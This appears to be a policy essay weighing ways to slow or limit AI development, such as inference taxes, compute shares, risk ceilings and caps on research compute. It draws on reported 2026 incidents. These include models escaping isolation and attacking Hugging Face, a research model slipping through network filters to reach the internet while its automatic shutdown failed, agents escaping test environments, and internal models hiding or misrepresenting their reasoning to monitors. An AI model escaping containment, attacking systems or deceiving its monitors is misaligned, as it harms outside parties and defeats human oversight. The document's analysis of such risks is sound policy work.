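Even an ordinary user can get around a simple quota. If each customer may generate a million tokens a day, the 10-million-token answer in the earlier example of inference scaling would take ten days, but someone with ten accounts might get it in one. The provider would have to find out who is behind each account, as banks do. Ansari observes that this is harder for inference than for training, where a few large customers book computers for long periods. Requests to a model arrive in huge numbers, often from other programs, and checking their purpose can mean reading private conversations.

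Ansari's ratings apply to large commercial providers, so we can learn little from them about models that people run at home. Deployment rules are a more promising way than a compute cap to limit what existing models do through an API. The rules are also easy to tighten if a new tool like Artex appears.

### A tax on use

Taxing inference would discourage heavy use without forbidding it. One proposal would tax only the deployment of models above a certain capability level. The tax is meant to slow job losses, on the reasoning that the number of workers AI displaces depends on how heavily companies use it. The government could adjust the tax as evidence came in. For dangers that may arrive suddenly, such as catastrophic misuse, the proposal relies mainly on a hard cap on the computing power AI companies use for research, along with a progressive tax below that cap and a limit on individual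 training runs.

Suppose a task costs an employer $60 when a person does it and $20 when a model does. A 100 percent tax would raise the model's price to $40, so the employer would still save money. The tax would have to reach 200 percent to make the prices equal. If the model's pre-tax price then fell to $4, the necessary rate would be 1,400 percent. With prices falling as fast as Gundlach and colleagues found, a government would have to raise the tax steeply every year to maintain its effect.

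A tax would do much less against crime. Paying $60 instead of $20 for a model will not deter attackers who expect to steal thousands of dollars, and those with stolen keys pay nothing. People who run open models on their own chips would also escape the tax, unless the government taxed the hardware too. The tax suits the gradual economic harm it was meant for, but it cannot replace the power to withdraw a dangerous model.

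### What withdrawal would cost

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* that 1.2 billion people used its products every week. If a pause closed all such services at once, students, programmers and small businesses would lose tools they use daily, though most have done nothing dangerous.

Withdrawing a single model causes a much smaller loss, because customers can switch to the next best one. Criminals can switch too, so the safety gained is only the difference in risk between the withdrawn model and the best substitute. For the bypass in the Amazon report, Anthropic's tests suggest that this difference was close to zero. Withdrawing every commercial model would remove more of the danger, but it would also push people toward open models that nobody filters or monitors. A government could reduce this effect by withdrawing only the most capable models and leaving weaker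 ones on sale, much as Anthropic sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8.

Businesses are also building open models into their own products. The Record (2026) reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* that the Republican chairs of two House committees criticised this trend in November. Their report lists Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor among the companies that use Chinese models, which are cheap and easy to adapt. The chairs call this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and they want the United States to develop more open models of its own.

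The chairs object to where the models come from rather than how capable they are, but their warning about delay would also apply to a pause. Telephone networks provide a precedent. Congress set up a programme in 2020 to pay small American carriers to replace equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, and many had not finished five years later. Software is easier to replace than a radio mast, and a company that calls a Chinese model through a hosting service could probably switch within weeks. An estimate of years is believable for a company that has spent a year fine-tuning the model on its own data, because it would have to repeat much of that work and might not know which of its suppliers use the same model.

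This is a reason to decide early which models a pause would cover. A ban on new uses causes little disruption if it comes before companies have built products around a model, and a later ban would still stop their dependence on the model from growing.

### Limits that cover only release

A government might avoid most of these problems by leaving current products alone and blocking only new releases. But companies could then keep training stronger models and reserve them for their own use. If a release limit lasted two years, Larch might be using Larch 5 internally while its customers still had Larch 2. The public and most politicians would judge AI by the older model. Outside researchers would have nothing newer to examine, even though outside researchers found the bypass in Fable 5. When the limit ended, society would have to adapt to several generations of progress at once.

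European law might not reveal much about these models either. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, explains in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the Act clearly covers models on the European market, but less clearly covers models that a company only uses internally. OpenAI did report the July attack on Hugging Face to the European authorities, but one of the models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had released that month. If a similar incident involved only unreleased models, a company could argue that it had no duty to report it.

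Supporters of a release limit can answer that an unreleased model has far fewer users, so far fewer people can misuse it. A company also needs customers to pay for its next training run, and investors may lose patience if it cannot sell its new model. Small developers would feel this pressure most. The limit would leave older models on sale, so a company with large revenues from them could afford to keep going.

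## Limits on research inside AI companies

A limit on releases would not have prevented the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, because no customer took part in it. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability and had reduced their safeguards to see everything they could do. As OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains, the models got past their isolation controls and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) names a second outside victim, Modal Labs.

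Neither a licence for public sales nor a cap on training compute would have covered this test. Some proposals therefore limit what AI companies do with their own computers, whatever the size of any single training run.

### The employees' letter

OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July. A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included senior executives. They ask the US government to support international work on technical and political tools for controlling the speed of automated AI development, according to the text that the blogger thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

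The signatories argue that society may need more time to improve security and oversight, but competition puts every company and country under heavy pressure not to slow down alone. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down, and they left open which activity the tools should limit.

Automated AI development is harder to limit than one large training run. It consists of running many experiments, generating training data, and using copies of a model to write and test code. Each activity can be too small to exceed a compute cap. But all of them need chips, so a government could limit how many chips a company uses for this work.

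### Dividing a company's chips

The AI Futures Project answered the letter in August with a plan that its forecasters had put together in about a week and called tentative. The plan starts with the simplest rule and moves to better but more difficult ones. The first rule, a stopgap, would require every chip in use to serve outside customers. A company could not train anything, and any chip that customers did not need would sit idle.

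The forecasters admit that companies might stockpile training data beforehand and that engineers would keep finding more efficient ways to run models. The stopgap also leaves no chips for safety research. The forecasters would like to allow some of this research, but an auditor would then have to tell it apart from research that makes models more capable.

The next rule would let training resume on a small scale. Companies would have to use at least 70 percent of their computing for outside customers, and either use at least 25 percent for safety research or donate it to outside safety organisations. At most 5 percent would remain for everything else, including training.

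The 25 percent share raises the same problem of telling the two kinds of research apart, and most projects mix the two. The forecasters would solve this by making companies publish the work. A company that used its safety chips to find a better training method would pay the whole cost and then have to give the method to its competitors, so it would have little reason to try.

If a company had to publish all its code, it might keep its newest models and methods out of the safety experiments, making the results less informative about the systems that matter most. The forecasters would therefore have companies publish their results and most of their code, but let them withhold details such as a model's design. Researchers could ask the auditors for further exceptions, and the auditors would see the complete records and make sure that any gain in capability became public. The safety share would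 start at only 5 percent, low enough that little would be lost if companies misused all of it, and could rise to 25 percent once the arrangement worked.

Auditors would also check that the customers were real. The auditors could come from a government agency or an independent organisation, and would have about as much access to the company's systems as an employee. The evaluation group METR has already had this kind of access at Anthropic. The forecasters would prefer auditors, but they think interviews with whistleblowers might be sufficient to verify the shares if penalties were harsh enough.

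The ban on training on customer data closes a loophole in the 70 percent share. Without the ban, a company could count a chip as serving customers while also using it for research. A chip that answers a customer's question produces text, and the company could train its next model on the best of it. An agent that repairs a customer's program produces a record of which attempts worked, which is even more useful. But the ban would also keep developers from training on records of what went wrong for customers, which help them correct a model's faults.

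The forecasters are confident that strict limits should apply by the time AI has fully automated software engineering, for which their median forecasts range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether strict limits would help today, but all would start trials now, beginning with a safety share of 5 to 20 percent.

### A million chips

Suppose that Larch, the invented company, owns a million chips. It uses 600,000 for research and training and 400,000 to serve customers.

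| Use | Before | Stopgap | 70/25/5 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside customers | 400,000 | 1,000,000 | 700,000 |
| Published safety research | 0 | 0 | 250,000 |
| Other research and training | 600,000 | 0 | 50,000 |

The 70/25/5 rule cuts Larch's research chips twelvefold, from 600,000 to 50,000. Progress would slow by less than that, because Larch would keep its researchers and drop its least promising experiments first. A simple way to express this is to let the speed of progress, S, depend on the number of research chips, R:

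S = k × R^a

A twelvefold cut makes progress about 3.5 times slower if a is 0.5 and 2.1 times slower if a is 0.3, though both values of a are illustrative. The forecasters also assume that published safety research would advance capability as much as another 5 percent of the chips would. Larch would then have the equivalent of 100,000 research chips, and its progress would be 2.4 times slower if a is 0.5.

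A limit set as a percentage also grows with the company. If Larch doubled its stock of chips every year, 5 percent of the total would be back at 600,000 after about three and a half years. The rule also allows a large training run. At 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, 50,000 chips could complete the run planned for Larch 3, 2 × 10^26 FLOP, in about 46 days, although Larch would have no chips left for other experiments during that time.

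Ending the rule could also be dangerous, because Larch could move all its chips back to research and have 20 times as many working on the next model as the day before. The forecasters raise this problem for long international agreements, under which idle chips might pile up for years. They consider it less serious for a short American slowdown, but in this example Larch could move its chips back just as quickly after one year as after ten.

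### More use of existing models

The AI Futures Project's rules would keep released models running and probably increase their use. Larch would have 75 percent more chips for customers under the 70/25/5 rule and 150 percent more under the stopgap.

In the earlier illustration, existing models posed a constant hazard of 0.01 a month, which gave an 11 percent chance of a catastrophe within a year. If the hazard grew in proportion to the chips that serve customers, that chance would rise to 19 percent under the 70/25/5 rule and 26 percent under the stopgap. Proportional growth is a pessimistic assumption, because most additional use would be harmless and many of the criminals of autumn 2026 ran open models that did not depend on any American company's chips. But cheaper access would still help the illegal resellers who supplied other criminals, and it would put more agents to work in companies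 that may not watch them closely.

The forecasters accept this for two reasons. Customers' payments would keep the companies in business, which makes the rule easier to impose, and chips that are serving customers can't be used to train a stronger model. The forecasters' plan focuses on existential risk, and they expect most of that risk to come from models more capable than today's.

The first reason depends on demand. If customers wanted only the 400,000 chips' worth of service they already bought, and the shares applied to chips in use, Larch could run about 571,000 chips in total, with fewer than 29,000 of them for research. Every 14 additional chips serving customers would allow one more for research. A rule intended to slow AI would therefore give Larch a reason to spread it faster, by cutting its prices or giving its service away.

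The second reason is stronger. Someone who mainly fears the next model should accept more use of the present one in return for a large cut in research, but someone who mainly fears hacking with existing models should accept this only if the same law also tightens filters and identity checks. A government could avoid much of the conflict by having the chips freed from research do safety research, as in Gan's plan, or by leaving them idle. Either choice would cost the companies revenue, so they would resist the rule harder.

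### A ceiling on estimated risk

The AI Futures Project regards shares of computing as a proxy for what it wants to limit, the chance of a catastrophe. In its model, most of the slowdown from a fixed share also comes while AI is still fairly weak. The group would prefer the slowdown to come later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI systems can do more of the safety research.

Their preferred rule would cap each company's estimated risk. Several independent organisations would study the company from inside and estimate the danger of its plans for the coming period, and the government would use a weighted average of their estimates. The danger has to be estimated in advance because nobody can learn from an irreversible accident afterwards.

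The example of 1 percent per company per month comes from a rough calculation. The forecasters suppose that at full speed, AI would take 1.5 years to go from automating software engineering to surpassing top experts at virtually all mental work, with a 75 percent chance that AI irreversibly takes power from humanity. They think careful regulation could lower that to about 40 percent while the United States stayed ahead of China. With n companies, m months and a monthly risk r for each company, the total risk is

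1 − (1 − r)^(n × m)

If three companies each run a 1 percent risk per month for 18 months, the total risk is 42 percent, close to the target. But 18 months is how long the dangerous period would last at full speed, and the rule is meant to lengthen it. If the period lasted 30 months, the same ceiling would allow a total risk of about 60 percent. To keep the total at 40 percent, the government would have to lower the ceiling to 0.57 percent a month. The rule therefore needs to limit total risk as well as monthly risk, or a company could run the maximum risk every month for as long as the slowdown lasted.

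The forecasters themselves call the 1 percent ceiling enormously high. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour of flight. A 1 percent risk spread evenly over a month is almost 14,000 times as high per hour, and the disaster would be far worse.

Unlike a limit on the share of computing, a risk ceiling rewards companies for withdrawing a risky model from internal use, monitoring more closely, and choosing training methods that are less efficient but safer. For example, if a company caught its model trying to give the next one its own aims, slowing down would help a little, but withdrawing the model would help much more. The ceiling also lets a company move faster when it has good evidence that doing so is safe.

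This approach depends on the assessors, however. Companies would press them for low estimates, and a hostile government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. Nobody can show that an estimate of 0.8 percent should have been 1.2 percent, whereas an auditor can count chips. The forecasters acknowledge these problems and add that monthly estimates may not reward research that produces results only after years.

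OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The long-term aim is a full safety case like those in aviation and nuclear power. The proposal sets no maximum risk, so a developer could thoroughly document a considerable danger without crossing any threshold that required it to stop.

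### A cap on all research compute

The proposal to tax the deployment of capable models would also put a hard cap on the total computing an AI company could use for research. Below the cap, a progressive tax would make each additional block of computing more expensive. A cap on single training runs would be a backstop against evasion. The government could change all three as evidence came in.

A training cap alone limits the size of each run but not the number of runs. Before any limit, Larch's 600,000 research chips could perform about 1.9 × 10^28 FLOP in a year. Under a cap of 10^25 FLOP per run, Larch could do almost 1,900 runs of the maximum size, or millions of small experiments with better methods, and use the results to train a more capable model in each permitted run. A cap on total research computing would limit this research too. If it allowed Larch the equivalent of 50,000 chips,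 the company could do about 160 maximum-size runs a year, with no computing left for other experiments.

The backstop is necessary because a company could use its whole total on a single run. In a year, 50,000 chips can perform about 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP, more than any of the earlier proposals would allow in a single run. Large runs are also easier to find. An auditor who overlooks a hundred small experiments among a company's ordinary work may still notice thousands of connected chips working on one model for weeks.

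A hard cap and a percentage treat competitors differently. Suppose that Alder, a smaller rival, has 200,000 chips and uses 120,000 of them for research. Under the 5 percent rule, Alder could use 10,000 for research and Larch 50,000, so Larch would keep its fivefold advantage. Under a hard cap of 50,000 for each company, the two would be equal, so Alder would probably support the hard cap. But Larch could get around a per-company limit by splitting itself in two or paying independent start-ups to do its research, and every new company would add to the industry's total.

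Like the age rules, both of these need an auditor to decide what counts as AI research. The stopgap's best feature is its simplicity, since it forbids all internal use and so avoids the question.

### What OpenAI stopped in 2026

No government has yet imposed any of these limits, but OpenAI stopped parts of its own work three times between July and October. OpenAI says it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters immediately after the Hugging Face attack, wherever the models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way to execute code, then reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume.

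On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning because of the attack and early evidence that the Astra model might be "Critical" for hacking. Smaller training runs and tests continued. Many other Astra projects were still waiting on that date to move to more secure systems, with safety research given priority. The new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing as the model activity it covered.

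OpenAI had promised more than this in its published policy. Fortune (2026) quotes its commitment to "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards, but OpenAI paused only part of Astra's development. The company also writes the safeguards and decides whether they are adequate, which makes the promise weaker than it sounds. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) links to a report that both GPT-6.2 models have a Critical rating for cybersecurity. OpenAI released them in November, three months after the same rating helped cause the August pause.

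The September pause was broader. On 20 September a research model that was supposed to work offline found a gap in OpenAI's network filters and contacted an outside chatbot for help with its task. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually.

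OpenAI first stopped that run and later decided to pause all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. It said in a statement that it would restart only after it had confirmed that it had closed the gap and its testers had attacked the system again (IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). It would not resume training the model that escaped, and planned a new run with more work on alignment. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company also said it expected to "hit pause" again.

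OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in the same week. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour.

| Decision | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Condition for restarting |
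|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause announced 18 August | Hugging Face attack; possible "Critical" hacking ability | Reinforcement learning on the latest models for release, for two weeks; the largest planned run for longer | Smaller training runs and tests | Safer research systems and wider monitoring; more evidence of alignment for the largest run |
| Pause of 20 September to 1 October | A research model reached the internet | Training, testing and tool use of the most capable models | Work with weaker models; use without tools | A confirmed repair and further attacks by testers |
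| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved, 28 September | Concern about unauthorised behaviour | Release of that model | Sales of earlier models; work on a successor | Meeting OpenAI's safety standards; GPT-6.2 Astra came out instead |

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, turned some of these emergency measures into standing rules. According to EconoTimes, a model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Training takes place without live internet access, and OpenAI has teams of its models continually try to break out so that staff can find gaps first. A central system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt a job. If that system fails, the frontier research models stop too, which addresses the kind of fault that let the September run continue. Much of the remaining danger is in the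 staff-use stage, because employees may then use a model with access to the internet and the company's systems.

On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Two weeks later, Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reported that Anthropic had temporarily paused some advanced training too.

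These pauses show that a large developer can stop training and resume it without closing its business. They were much milder than the rules the forecasters propose. An 11-day halt removes about 3 percent of a year's research time, while the 70/25/5 rule would remove 92 percent of Larch's research chips. Each company also chose its own trigger and decided for itself when it had met its conditions. Incidents or worrying test results prompted all three of OpenAI's decisions, so the company acted only after something had gone wrong or nearly had.

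### Stronger models kept inside

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported in late November that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than those on sale. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in tests. Many employees no longer believed that the companies could release them safely. The sources are anonymous, but the gap in ability is partly on public record, since an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

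Staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. That would keep the models away from criminals, and fewer people would depend on them. It would also keep the strongest models in the one place where they can help build their successors, with access to valuable code and enormous numbers of chips. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Some employees wanted to stop training new models altogether.

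A limit on release does not restrict models used only inside the company. The nine-month rule would keep a new model out of research for a time but would not stop the company from testing it. The 70/25/5 rule would reduce the number of copies, though perhaps not by enough. If each of the 1,200 agents in the July attack had used eight chips, a deliberately high estimate, they would have needed 9,600, less than a fifth of the research chips that Larch would keep. The company might even have counted such a test as safety research. A cap on research computing slows the development of stronger models but does little to contain those a company already has.

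A risk ceiling could apply to internal models, since assessors can ask what a model might do during a test and who could stop it. But they would need reliable evidence. Mills reports that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or misrepresented it to the people monitoring them. If this is common, assessors who rely on the written reasoning will underestimate the risk most for the most dangerous models.

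OpenAI's leaders now want rules that would also bind their competitors. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 23 November that Jakub Pachocki had proposed a shared limit on development based on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. In September, President Trump had said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

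The first binding limit on internal research may come from a court. California sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped from test environments, and asked the court to order safeguards. Such an order could cover internal tests that customers never see, and OpenAI could not relax it if a competitor moved ahead. It would not bind Anthropic or any other developer.
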